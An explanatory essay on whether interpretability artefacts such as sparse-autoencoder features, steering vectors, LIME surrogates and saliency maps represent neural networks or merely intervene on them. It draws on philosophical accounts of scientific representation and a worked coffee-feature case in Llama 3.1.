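# Do interpretability methods represent neural networks or only intervene on them?

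## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its methods produce artefacts such as heat maps over an input, dictionaries of internal "features", circuit diagrams, and vectors that alter a model's behaviour when researchers add them to its internal state. "Artefact" here means anything that an interpretability method outputs, and doesn't imply that the output is spurious. Researchers usually present an artefact as a finding about the network. It is an open and partly philosophical question whether an artefact represents what a network computes, as a map represents a coastline, or does some other job.

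The question is easiest to see in a single case. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model from Meta. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's internal state as a combination of many units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another language model, o4-mini, labeled feature 9463 at layer 18 "mentions of coffee and related terms", based on samples of text on which the feature was active.

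Ronge and colleagues gave Llama a passage about a busy café. The feature responded to "coffee" and "espresso", and more strongly the closer a word was to coffee in meaning, but it missed "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema". It also responded in German and Japanese translations. They then changed the feature's value while the model wrote. Given the words "My favorite drink is", the unaltered model wrote about margaritas and mojitos. When they raised the value, it wrote that it usually drinks its coffee black. A prompt about a part of the Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil normally led to "100% Arabica coffee". When they lowered the value, the model wrote "100% natural" and then described vitamins and protein.

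These results fit three accounts of what the feature is. It may be a true description, meaning that Llama has an internal pattern at layer 18 that stands for coffee and the autoencoder found it. It may be a handle, a vector that makes talk of coffee more or less likely when someone intervenes on it, regardless of what the network does without intervention. Or it may be a product of the tool. An autoencoder splits every internal state into units and the labelling model labels each one, so together they could produce a tidy list of concepts even if the network organised its computation quite differently.

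A neighbouring feature shows that an intervention can work even when the label of the feature it targets is wrong. Feature 30028 at layer 29 is labelled "references to coffee", but Ronge and colleagues found that it also responds to "coffin", apparently because it tracks the letters "coff". They suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something. The unaltered model wrote about a coffin, while the altered one avoided the word and used others, such as "casket". Nobody who trusted the label would have predicted this effect.

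### Layers, activations, directions and interventions

A neural network consists of units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes the result through a fixed function. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors, and no engineer decides in advance what a given neuron should stand for. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it on. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations vary with the input. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list holds roughly 4,000 numbers.

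A list of 4,000 numbers also gives the coordinates of a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed list *v* of 4,000 numbers, scaled to have length one. Multiplying an activation *h* by *v* entry by entry and adding the products gives *h·v*, which measures how far *h* extends along *v*. Much interpretability work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Physics Steering* (2025) states as the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, one neuron can take part in many unrelated concepts. The directions need not be perpendicular, so a layer can hold more concepts than it has dimensions. The hypothesis seems to hold in many cases but not all.

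In an intervention, the researcher sets some part of the activations to a chosen value and observes what changes downstream. The simplest kind, activation steering, replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the size of the change. In the coffee experiments, Ronge and colleagues replaced the feature's value *a* with *a* + *ca*, where *c* is the steering coefficient. A coefficient of 0 leaves the model as it was, 2 triples the value, and −1 would delete the feature. The −2 used in the Swedish breakfast test therefore went beyond deletion and reversed the feature's sign.

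### Two relations under one word

Machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate pattern of activations a "representation". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) distinguishes this loose usage from the narrower one in philosophy, where a representation is a component of a system whose function is to encode information about things outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. Even in the narrower sense, the claim that feature 9463 "represents coffee" mixes a relation between the network and the world with one between the artefact and the network. Some pattern inside Llama stands for coffee, and the vector and its label are about that pattern.

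Williams and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind that helps keep these apart. The vehicle of a representation is the thing that does the representing, such as a symbol, a signal or some aspect of a system's activity. The content is what the vehicle stands for. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives the example of a map, where the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

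Interpretability researchers use "feature" for both contents and vehicles. The essay collects examples from two influential papers in the field. In one, features are mostly parts of the network, "connected by weights". In the other, they are mostly things in the input image, like the colour red or a dog's snout. This ambiguity does harm because it hides the difference between two research questions. One is about content, such as whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things. The other is about vehicles, such as whether the model represents them with single neurons or with directions spread over many neurons, and it may call for different methods.

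Both works apply the distinction to patterns inside networks. It applies just as well to the artefacts researchers make. These have their own vehicle and content, and also a target, which is the thing they are supposed to be about.

| | The network represents the world | The artefact represents the network |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | A pattern of activations at one layer | A vector with its label |
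| What it is about | Coffee, as it comes up in the text | That pattern in Llama 3.1 |
| An error would be | The pattern becomes active where there is no coffee | The label reads "coffee" and the pattern tracks the letters "coff" |

The two kinds of error are hard to tell apart from outside. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* discusses an old philosophical puzzle about the network's own errors. Suppose a pattern becomes active when a network receives pictures of horses, and also when it receives a picture of a cow at night. The pattern might stand for horses, in which case the network has made a mistake, or it might stand for "horse, or cow at night", in which case it hasn't. A record of when the pattern is active fits both readings equally well.

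One remedy in the dialogue appeals to function. A heart's function is to pump blood, even on the day it fails, because evolution selected hearts for pumping. Likewise, a pattern might stand for horses because training optimised it to respond to horses, even if it does so imperfectly. A reader commenting below the dialogue proposes looking at consequences instead. If the network goes on to predict a horse's coat, and better light shows black and white spots, then the network was wrong. Both approaches require information beyond the activations.

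Another possibility is an artefact: the autoencoder's direction may be slightly off, so that the network's own horse pattern never responded to the cow. For the coffin feature, the steering result helps to choose between the explanations. The altered model lost the word "coffin" but kept the meaning, a box for the dead. This is evidence against the idea that Llama had confused coffins with coffee, and for the idea that the pattern concerns spelling and was mislabelled.

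### Reading and intervening in one criterion

What would it take for a part of a network to represent a concept? Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, complains that machine-learning researchers are vague on this point and so offer anecdotes where they should offer testable hypotheses. His own answer has two conditions. A model represents a learned concept *C* in a model part *U* if:

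- *U* is active when the model meets instances of *C* (coactivation);
- removing or manipulating *U* takes away or changes the role of *C* in the model's prediction (functional role).

The conditions correspond to two abilities that concepts give people. Someone who has the concept of a metro can tell that Munich and London both have one. A child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has never seen. Both abilities come in degrees, so the child may be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones. By analogy, a network represents addition in a part *U* if *U* is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve ordinary sums without it. *U* may be a variable, a parameter or some combination of these, so it could be a direction or a single neuron. Freiesleben finds the evidence for single neurons weak because those that supposedly represent a concept often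 respond to it only faintly and do not share its functional role.

Researchers can test for coactivation by showing the network various inputs and recording what happens inside, without changing anything. To establish functional role, they have to intervene, however many recordings they have, because a part may be active whenever coffee comes up and still have no influence on what the model writes. So on Freiesleben's criterion, a claim about representation includes a claim about what an intervention would do.

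The coffee features fit the criterion imperfectly. Feature 9463 doesn't activate on some coffee words, so its coactivation is partial. The coffin feature is a problem because the coactivation condition, taken literally, concerns only instances of the concept, so a part that responds to both coffee and coffins could meet it for coffee. A usable test therefore has to include cases where the part should not activate. Ronge and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on feature 9463, with four groups of sentences that ranged from quantum physics to a man sipping a cappuccino. Both the maximum and the average activation rose from each group to the next.

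Ronge and colleagues also test something different from what Freiesleben defines. Freiesleben says he means representation in the scientific sense, as the variable *m* in Newton's law of gravity represents mass, and his *U* is a part of the model itself, so his criterion concerns the relation between network and world. Ronge and colleagues adopt the criterion as a working hypothesis for autoencoder features, which are units in the auxiliary network, not in Llama. If a feature meets the criterion, something the autoencoder picked out responds to coffee and can affect talk of coffee. Concluding that a part of Llama does the same requires a further premise about how the autoencoder relates to Llama.

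### Hacking's distinction

The contrast between reading and intervening has a longer history in the philosophy of science. Hacking (1983) divided his book *Representing and Intervening* into two parts, one on theories, which describe the world, and one on experiments, which manipulate it. His chapter *Experiment* (1983) opens with the complaint that philosophers of science write a great deal about theories and neglect experiments, technology and the ways in which people use what they know to change things. He cites Francis Bacon, who taught that we must observe nature and also "twist the lion's tail". Hacking argued that experiments often proceed independently of theory. He also took successful manipulation of a thing as a reason to believe that it is real, even if the theories about it turn out to be wrong.

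An interpretability method can be valuable even if it only intervenes. People have often controlled things reliably before they could describe them correctly, and a vector that dependably stopped a model from giving dangerous instructions would be worth having whatever it was called. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the field should shift its focus from interpreting internal representations to reliably predicting and controlling outputs. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) lists understanding and control as two separate uses of intervention. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that the two aims compete, because work that has to beat simpler methods on a practical measure is kept for its score rather than for the understanding it produced. It recommends committing to one aim or the other.

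Representing and intervening can also support each other, as Hacking's best-known example shows. He asked whether we see through a microscope, or how a biologist can tell a real structure in a cell from one the instrument created. Part of his answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), is that biologists interfere with what they look at. They stain the cell or inject fluid into it and expect its colour or shape to change in a certain way. When it does, they have more reason to trust both the microscope and the observation. *Scientific theories as intervening representations* (2006) goes further and treats theories themselves as networks of representations that intervene, so the dichotomy disappears.

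Interpretability researchers argue much like the biologists. Anthropic's team, whose work Ronge and colleagues set out to replicate, turned features up and down to check whether the outputs changed as the features' labels suggested. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likewise calls steering an important test of whether an explanation captures a mechanism or only a correlation, but warns that steering may suppress a visible symptom while leaving the underlying computation unchanged.

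How much such a test supports a description depends on what the description predicted. "This feature is about coffee" predicts more coffee in the output when the feature is turned up, and feature 9463 passes. But the claim that the vector is only a handle predicts the same result. To favour the description, a researcher needs a result that the handle account does not predict, such as finding the same pattern at work when the model writes about coffee without intervention. The label on feature 9463 also rests on one autoencoder, whereas Hacking's biologists could look at the same cell through microscopes that work on different physical principles. It would be a preposterous coincidence if all of them produced the same pattern of dots by error.

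## What accounts of scientific models require of a representation

We can test a description only if we know what it claims about its target, and a vector labelled "coffee" does not specify such a claim. Philosophers of science have long worked on the same problem for scientific models, which people study to learn about something else. They disagree about what makes a model represent anything, and their disagreement also applies to the artefacts of interpretability.

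Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, use the example of a shipbuilder choosing a new engine for the SS Monterey, an ocean liner too slow for its run between San Francisco and Honolulu. A guess could be expensive, so she makes a scale model of the hull, tows it through a tank of water and measures the resistance. She then has to infer from this measurement how much resistance the liner will meet at sea, and each account of representation explains that inference differently.

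### Misrepresenting and not representing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) sets out conditions that any account of representation should meet. A model has to support surrogative reasoning, which means drawing conclusions about a target by studying the model. The word "atom" refers to atoms, but nobody learns about atoms by studying the word. Representation also has a direction, since a model hull represents a liner but the liner doesn't represent the model. An account should make sense of models that have no target, such as a model hull for a ship that is never built. It should also explain how the mathematics in a model applies to physical things, and it has to allow for misrepresentation.

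Suppose the shipbuilder has no plans of the liner and uses an empty barrel as her model. When she sees the ship, she realises that the barrel has the wrong shape. Nguyen and Frigg say that the barrel still represented the liner, but inaccurately. Similarly, J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" model is a model of the atom, although its distribution of charge is wrong. What makes something a representation of a target is therefore a separate question from what makes the representation accurate. If nobody had used the barrel as a model, it would not have represented the liner at all, so it could not have represented it inaccurately.

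Accuracy comes in degrees, and what counts as accurate enough depends on the model's purpose. Accuracy to within five millimetres is excellent for an architect's model but disastrous for a model of a molecule. Ptolemy's model of the heavens puts the Earth at the centre, but navigators can still use it because it gives the positions of stars and planets quite well.

On the least demanding account, a thing represents whatever somebody says it represents. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen argue that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if a person at the dinner table stipulates that it does. But the stipulation doesn't tell anyone how to learn about Madagascar from a salt shaker. If the pepper mill stands for Mozambique, the guests can use the two objects to work out which country lies further east, but only with a further rule that relates positions on the table to geography. Callender and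 Cohen reply that this concerns how useful a representation is, not whether it is one.

### Resemblance

A much older idea is that a model represents its target by resembling it. The shipbuilder copies the liner's shape, and she would learn little from a hull of a different shape. If representation were just resemblance, surrogative reasoning would be easy to explain, because she could find the features the two hulls share in the small one and expect them in the large one.

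But resemblance fails most of the conditions as a definition of representation. Any two things share some property, and Nguyen and Frigg give the example of a mug and a dog that are both in East London. Counting only relevant properties removes such cases, but resemblance is still symmetric, so the liner would also represent the hull. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has no connection with Churchill, so Putnam denied that the trail represents him. The barrel is the most serious problem because it doesn't share the liner's shape. On this definition, it doesn't represent that shape and so can't misrepresent it.

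Structuralists look for shared structure instead of shared properties. A structure is a set of elements with relations among them, and all that matters is which elements stand in which relations. A grandfather, his daughter and her son, related by descent, have the same structure as three books of different lengths, related by "has fewer pages than". Two structures are isomorphic if their elements can be paired one to one so that a relation holds among elements of one exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their partners. We can use the pairing to translate any structural fact about a model into a claim about its target, so the account suits mathematical models well.

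Isomorphism is also symmetric, however, and it requires a perfect match, so an inaccurate model again represents nothing. Some structuralists therefore use weaker mappings, which can be one-directional or allow omissions. But structure alone doesn't determine what a model represents, since a pendulum has the same mathematical structure as a certain electric circuit. An ocean liner is also a physical object, not a set with relations. Somebody has to decide which of its parts count as elements and which relations matter, and other decisions would give other structures. This is one reason critics find structure-matching too easy to satisfy.

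Ronald Giere's version of the similarity account adds a user. On his view, the shipbuilder uses the hull to represent the liner by hypothesizing that the two are alike in certain respects and to a certain degree, for a certain purpose. This explains why the barrel misrepresents the liner, since she proposed a likeness that doesn't hold, and why the ant represents nothing, since it proposed no likeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a drawback, which is that the user's proposal now makes the hull a representation. Resemblance can still serve as a test of accuracy, or as one style of representing among several.

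Even as a test of accuracy it fits the towing tank badly. One might expect the shipbuilder to tow the hull at the speed planned for the liner. In fact the two have to make the same pattern of waves, and for that a smaller hull must move more slowly. For a model built at a scale of 1 to *s*, the rules are:

- speed of the liner = √*s* × speed of the model;
- wave-making resistance of the liner = *s*³ × wave-making resistance of the model.

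So the speeds must differ, and the resistance grows with the cube of the scale. A defender of resemblance can answer that the speeds differ so that the wave patterns match. Nguyen and Frigg accept this but think it explains little about how the shipbuilder reasons. She uses scaling rules that connect unlike quantities, and the label "resemblance" is added afterwards. Their simpler example is the map of the London Underground, on which a light blue line stands for the Victoria line. Nothing about the Victoria line is light blue, but travellers rely on the colour to change trains correctly.

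### Inference and interpretation

Mauricio Suárez takes surrogative reasoning as basic rather than looking for a relation that would explain it. On his inferential view, a model represents a target only if the model's "representational force" points to the target and the model allows competent, informed people to draw specific conclusions about it. The towed hull meets both conditions, since shipbuilders take it to be about the liner and know how to draw conclusions about engines from tank measurements.

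This view allows for misrepresentation, because a person can draw an inference from a model correctly and still reach a false conclusion. For example, someone who infers from Ptolemy's model that the planets circle the Earth has read the model correctly. The view also covers models without targets, since representational force, unlike reference, doesn't require an existing object.

Suárez deliberately offers only necessary conditions, and declines to explain what representational force consists in or why the inferences work. He defends this by comparing his account to theories of truth on which there is nothing deep to say about what all true sentences have in common. Nguyen and Frigg object that the natural counterpart of truth is accurate representation, not representation as such. Even if nothing informative is true of all models, one can still ask what licenses the inferences from this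 particular hull.

Gabriele Contessa makes a similar complaint. If the user's ability to draw inferences is a brute fact, he writes, it becomes "as mysterious and unfathomable as soothsaying or divination". He grounds the ability in the user's interpretation of the model. The user takes the model to stand for the target, each relevant object in the model to stand for exactly one object in the target, and each relevant property or relation to stand for one of the same type. For the shipbuilder, the small hull stands for the liner's hull, the tank water for the sea, and the model's speed and resistance for the liner's. Once she adopts this interpretation, the small hull represents the liner for her, and she can turn findings about the hull into claims about the liner.

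Critics have found misrepresentation a problem for this account too. Read strictly, Contessa's conditions require the target to contain the objects and properties that the user maps onto it, so a model with a part the target lacks would fail to represent it. José Díez has revised the conditions to deal with this. The account also needs an addition to handle the towing tank, because the shipbuilder has to know which speed of the liner a given speed of the model stands for, not just that speed stands for speed.

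### Denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation

Frigg and Nguyen's own account, called DEKI after its four conditions, makes that translation a separate step. It starts from an object *X*, such as a piece of shaped wood, and an interpretation *I*, which pairs properties of the wood with properties of a ship's hull. Together they form the model *M*. The model is already a hull-representation, just as a painting of a unicorn is a unicorn-representation although there are no unicorns. To represent a particular ship, the SS Monterey, it must also meet the four conditions.

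Denotation is the relation between a name and what it names. The shipbuilder can make the model denote the Monterey just by deciding that it does, as with the salt shaker.

The properties that matter in a model are the ones it exemplifies. An object exemplifies a property if it both has the property and refers to it. Sartori (2026), in *Representation and Artefactualism*, illustrates this with cloth samples in a curtain shop. A sample may have come from China by boat, but in the shop it exemplifies only its colour and fabric. The model hull likewise has a colour and a maker, but in the tank it exemplifies its shape, its speed and the resistance it meets. Someone who drew conclusions about the liner from the colour of the wood would be misunderstanding the model.

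In keying-up, a key translates the properties *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ that the model exemplifies into the properties *Q*₁, …, *Q*ₘ that the user will attribute to the target. Suppose the model is a hundredth of the liner's length, moves at 1 metre per second and meets a wave-making resistance of 0.5 newtons. The square-root rule gives the liner a speed of 10 metres per second, and the cube rule gives it a resistance of 500,000 newtons. Their product, 5 megawatts, is the power needed to overcome wave-making resistance alone. A naive key that multiplied the resistance by 100 would have given only 50 newtons. Friction along the hull follows a different rule, so the shipbuilder has to deal with it separately. Some keys are trivial and carry the properties over unchanged, while others correct for an idealization, such as a pendulum without friction.

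To impute a property is to claim that the target has it. The shipbuilder attributes the resulting resistance to the Monterey, and she may be wrong. Sartori therefore defines an accurate representation as one that meets all four conditions and whose target has the properties imputed to it. A representation need not resemble its target. Litmus paper, for example, represents the acidity of a solution by its colour, which is nothing like acidity.

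Stating the key separately lets us distinguish misreading a model from correctly reading an inaccurate one. A shipbuilder who applies the naive key to the tank results misreads her model. If she applies the right key to a badly carved hull, she reads the model correctly but will still buy the wrong engine. Sartori calls these failures of internal and external correctness. The way the model was built and interpreted justifies a reading of it, but a claim about the liner needs evidence from outside the model, such as a measurement at sea or an independent theory. Jared Millson and Mark Risjord criticize the account on this point, arguing that DEKI's conditions alone can't separate justified inferences from unjustified ones.

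### Substantive and deflationary accounts

Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, sorts these positions into two families. Substantive accounts explain successful surrogative reasoning by a relation between model and target, such as similarity, shared structure or denotation, even when users help to establish it. Deflationary accounts deny that any such relation explains this success and tie representation to the practices a community uses to draw and justify its inferences. Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between the two. Kieval counts DEKI as substantive, while Tarja Knuuttila, whom Sartori cites, counts it as deflationary because it relies on users.

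Some deflationary accounts demand more than Suárez's. Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord hold that a model represents a target if and only if it yields scientifically justified answers to questions about that target. Justification requires that the conclusion follow from the model and answer a relevant question, that scientists have interpreted the parts of the model appropriately and supplied its values by sound measurement, and that nothing defeat the inference. The shipbuilder could meet all these conditions with a carefully made hull but not with the barrel, at least once she had seen the ship.

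Kieval applies the contrast to deep networks that scientists use to predict natural phenomena, and asks whether such a network represents the phenomenon. In a linear statistical model, each weight belongs to a named variable, so a scientist can say how changing that variable affects the prediction while the others stay fixed. A deep network passes its inputs through many nonlinear layers, and a typical weight doesn't correspond to anything identifiable in the phenomenon. Scientists infer something about the world from the network's output, but they have no agreed way of reading its parts as parts of the phenomenon. Kieval concludes that substantive accounts must deny that such networks represent. Deflationary accounts could accept that they do, but only by stretching surrogative inference until almost any calculation counts. He proposes looking at how people build networks. If they choose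 an architecture based on theory about the phenomenon, that choice gives the network's structure some empirical meaning and gives users a defeasible reason to trust inferences from it.

He also considers whether interpretability could supply the missing reading. He mentions linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, and activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another. He thinks these are "directed at the wrong target" because they explain the network rather than the world. A probe might show that a weather network uses humidity without giving a meteorologist a usable model of the weather.

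This is no objection to an artefact whose intended target is the network. But such an artefact would still fail the substantive accounts, for the same reason Kieval doubts generic networks, if people calculated predictions about the network from it without any agreed way of reading its parts as parts of that network.

### Models as tools

Artefactualists doubt that an account of models should start with representation. They regard models as tools that people build and use, and think much of the learning comes from using them. Margaret Morrison and Mary Morgan described models as instruments that mediate between theory and data and are partly independent of both. Knuuttila wants to loosen what she calls the "representational bind", the idea that models give knowledge because they represent their targets more or less accurately. For the towing tank, an artefactualist would ask how the builder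 shaped the hull, what the material allows and what she learned by varying the speed.

Guilherme Sanches de Oliveira turns the point into a dilemma for anyone who holds that models are representations and that we learn from them for that reason. If users decide what represents what, a model can represent its target and be badly wrong about it, so the fact that it represents the target cannot explain why anyone learns from it. Sartori replies that only accurate representation explains success, and that accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's decision. A person may take a pencil as a model of the universe, but it will be a bad model whatever the person intends. Sartori thereby concedes that calling something a representation implies nothing about its value until someone has checked what it imputes to its target.

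Sartori also grants that many uses of models are not representational. A model hull designed for a ship that doesn't yet exist denotes nothing, and its key gives instructions for building the ship, whereas the tank model's key gives claims about a liner. Biologists sometimes practise a genetic technique on fruit flies before using it on mice. This transfers know-how, and they need not attribute any property of the fly to the mouse. Such cases can still involve interpretation and exemplification, so in DEKI's terms the objects are models, but no properties are imputed to a target.

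He therefore proposes to combine the two views, treating representation as one of several uses of a model and allowing that users revise interpretations and keys as they work. He adds that these uses depend on one another. A technique developed on flies, for example, will fail in mice unless the two are alike in the relevant respects, and the assumption that they are is representational. On this view, an interpretability artefact could be only a tool. A vector would be one if engineers used it only for steering, without making any claim about how the network works. It would become a representation once someone used it to attribute a property to the network.

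### Five questions for an artefact

The accounts differ about what is essential, but together they cover what a person has to specify before anyone can assess a claim that one thing represents another. The table applies five questions to the towed hull and to feature 9463, the coffee feature in Llama 3.1.

| Question | Hull in the tank | Coffee feature |
|---|---|---|
| What is the vehicle? | The shaped hull, under tow | A direction at layer 18, with its label and its value on each token |
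| What is the target? | The resistance that the SS Monterey meets at a given speed | Llama's activations at layer 18, or its mechanism, or its outputs |
| What ties one to the other? | The shipbuilder built the hull to the liner's shape and uses it to stand for the liner | Researchers trained the autoencoder on Llama's activations and take the feature to be about them |
| What is the key? | The square-root rule for speed, the cube rule for wave-making resistance | Unstated |
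| What would show the claim false? | The liner meets a different resistance at sea | It depends on the target and the key |

The coffee column's main weakness as a representation is its key, because a high value might mean that the text is about coffee, that a coffee word is likely to come next, or that the current word is close to coffee in meaning. Different experiments would refute each of these claims. The feature responds more strongly to words closer in meaning to coffee, which fits the third claim best, but the label leaves all of this out. The target needs to be specified just as carefully, because a feature could describe the activations at layer 18 accurately but play little part in what Llama writes.

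Llama is in one respect an easier target than an atom or an economy, because researchers can read every weight and repeat any run. Once they have decided what would count as failure, they can usually test for it.

### Where the verdicts differ

The accounts disagree about feature 30028, which is labelled "references to coffee" but apparently tracks the letters "coff". On the plain resemblance view, the labelled feature doesn't represent a coffee pattern in Llama, because there is no such pattern to match. Giere would call it a misrepresentation, if someone had proposed the match. Suárez's conditions also seem to hold, since people take the feature to be about Llama and informed users can draw specific conclusions from it, some of them false. Contessa requires a user who has adopted an interpretation. DEKI also requires a key, so a bare label might not yet impute anything definite. On the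 account of Khalifa, Millson and Risjord, the coffin result plausibly defeats the inference from the label, in which case the feature doesn't represent a coffee pattern either.

A permissive account therefore counts almost any artefact in use as a representation. Sartori objects that inferentialism would treat a design, a practice organism and a measuring device as representations, because people draw inferences from each. On such an account, heat maps and feature dictionaries represent networks, but this is a weak claim. The dispute is then about accuracy, meaning which properties people attribute to the network based on the artefact and whether the network has them. On a stricter account, an artefact counts as a representation only if there is already some evidence on these points. Two researchers could thus agree on every measurement of feature 30028 and still disagree about whether it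 represents anything, but neither could keep inferring from its label that Llama was processing coffee.

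## Local surrogates and saliency maps

Unlike Feature 9463, which had a label but no key, two older kinds of artefact, local surrogates and saliency maps, come with a key because a formula defines every number in them. Researchers use both to explain a single output by asking which parts of the input mattered to it. A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a network on inputs close to the case in question. A saliency map gives each pixel of an image a number for its importance, usually shown as a heat map.

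### How LIME builds a surrogate

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It needs only a model's outputs, never its weights, so it works on any classifier. To explain one prediction, LIME goes through five steps:

1. It divides the input *x* into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
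2. It makes many altered copies by removing parts at random, for example by greying out patches. A list *z*′ of ones and zeros records which parts each copy *z* still has.
3. It runs the network on every copy and notes the output *f*(*z*), such as the probability of "Labrador".
4. It gives each copy a weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
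5. It fits a linear model *g*(*z*′) = *w*·*z*′ that makes the weighted error Σ π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² as small as possible, using no more than *K* parts so that a person can take in the result.

The coefficients *w* are the explanation. A large positive coefficient for a word means that, among texts close to the original, the network's score tends to be higher when the word is present. Anyone can test this by deleting the word and running the network again.

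Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. LIME gave high coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic, a problem that the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed. "Posting" had a high coefficient because it occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

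Ribeiro and colleagues also describe where LIME fails. A list of present and absent patches cannot explain why a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image. If the network's output is highly nonlinear even near the input being explained, no linear model will fit, although LIME can measure the poor fit on its own samples and report it. They considered LIME fairly robust to random sampling because it gives little weight to distant copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

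### The gradient, and one example worked through

The simplest saliency map is the gradient. If *S* is the network's score for a class and *x* is the image, the map is ∂*S*/∂*x*, a list with one number per pixel that measures how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. To compute it, software runs the image through the network, then applies the chain rule layer by layer from the score back to the pixels. This requires access to the network's weights, but LIME does not.

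Take a model with two inputs that computes *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, and the case (3, 2), where the output is 6. The rate of change with respect to *x*₁ is *x*₂, and with respect to *x*₂ it is *x*₁, so the gradient is (2, 3). The linear model that touches *f* at this point is:

*g* = 6 + 2(*x*₁ − 3) + 3(*x*₂ − 2) = 2*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − 6

A version of LIME that nudged the inputs evenly in all directions, instead of switching them off, would converge to the same *g* given enough samples. At (3.1, 2.1), *g* gives 6.5 and the true value is 6.51. At (4, 4), *g* gives 14 and the true value is 16. The error is exactly (*x*₁ − 3)(*x*₂ − 2), so it is tiny near (3, 2) and grows as both inputs move away from that point.

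Neither the gradient nor *g* shows how the model arrives at 6. The model might multiply the inputs or compute ((*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − (*x*₁ − *x*₂)²)/4, which is (25 − 1)/4 here. The two procedures give the same output for all inputs, so they have the same gradient and the same surrogate everywhere. The target of these artefacts is therefore local behaviour, meaning how the output varies near one case, and a claim about mechanism needs other evidence.

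Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several variants of the gradient map. One multiplies each gradient entry by the input value. Another, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. A related method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players and treats the inputs as the players. These methods give different numbers for the same model at the same point:

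| Method, applied at (3, 2) | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | What a number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 3 | Rise in the output per unit of a very small increase in this input |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | Estimated fall in the output if this input alone went to zero |
| Integrated gradients or SHAP, starting from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | This input's share of the rise from 0 to 6 |

Each of these numbers is correct for the quantity its method measures. By the gradient, *x*₂ matters more than *x*₁, while by the other methods they matter equally. A heat map labelled only "importance" doesn't show which quantity it plots, so readers who assume the wrong one will draw false conclusions from a correct calculation.

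### The rationalization objection

Many critics think that such artefacts cannot explain a network at all. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls their argument the rationalization objection. The critics argue that a surrogate probably gives little understanding of the network, because it computes a different function and sometimes gives different answers. It therefore offers a plausible story in place of the real reasons. Fleisher quotes Boris Babic and colleagues, who call the apparent benefit "fool's gold".

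The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of this kind "must be wrong" on some inputs, because if a simple surrogate matched the network on every input, nobody would need the network. She concluded that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use models simple enough to read.

Her argument shows that a surrogate is wrong somewhere, but not that it is wrong near the case it was made for. The linear model *g* is off by 0.01 at (3.1, 2.1), which is near that case, and by 2 at (4, 4), which is too far away for *g* to be used. The complaint that the surrogate works differently from the network counts against anyone who presents LIME's coefficients as the network's reasoning, but not against someone who uses them to predict what happens when a word is deleted.

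Fleisher accepts that surrogates work differently and are imperfect, but denies that they therefore give little understanding. Scientific models are often false in the same two ways. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact. A well-known model of why vampire bats share food treats the population as infinite and its reproduction as asexual. Both help people to understand their targets, and Fleisher identifies three things that such idealizations do:

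- They make a model simple enough to grasp.
- They flag factors that make no difference, by giving them an obviously false value such as zero.
- They suppress some real influences so that one pattern stands out.

He finds all three in LIME. Its linear models are simple, it greys out the patches it treats as irrelevant, and it ignores large changes to the input to isolate the effects of small ones. His example is a classifier from the original LIME paper that separated wolves from huskies. LIME highlighted the snow in the background, not the animals. A linear model over patches misrepresents the network's computation, but it gave developers good reason to expect the classifier to fail on wolves without snow.

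Fleisher defends the method in principle but doesn't guarantee that particular uses of it succeed. He grants that mistakes can also simplify, so a distortion doesn't count as an idealization just because it simplifies. He also reports that LIME and SHAP often pick out different features as most important for the same decision.

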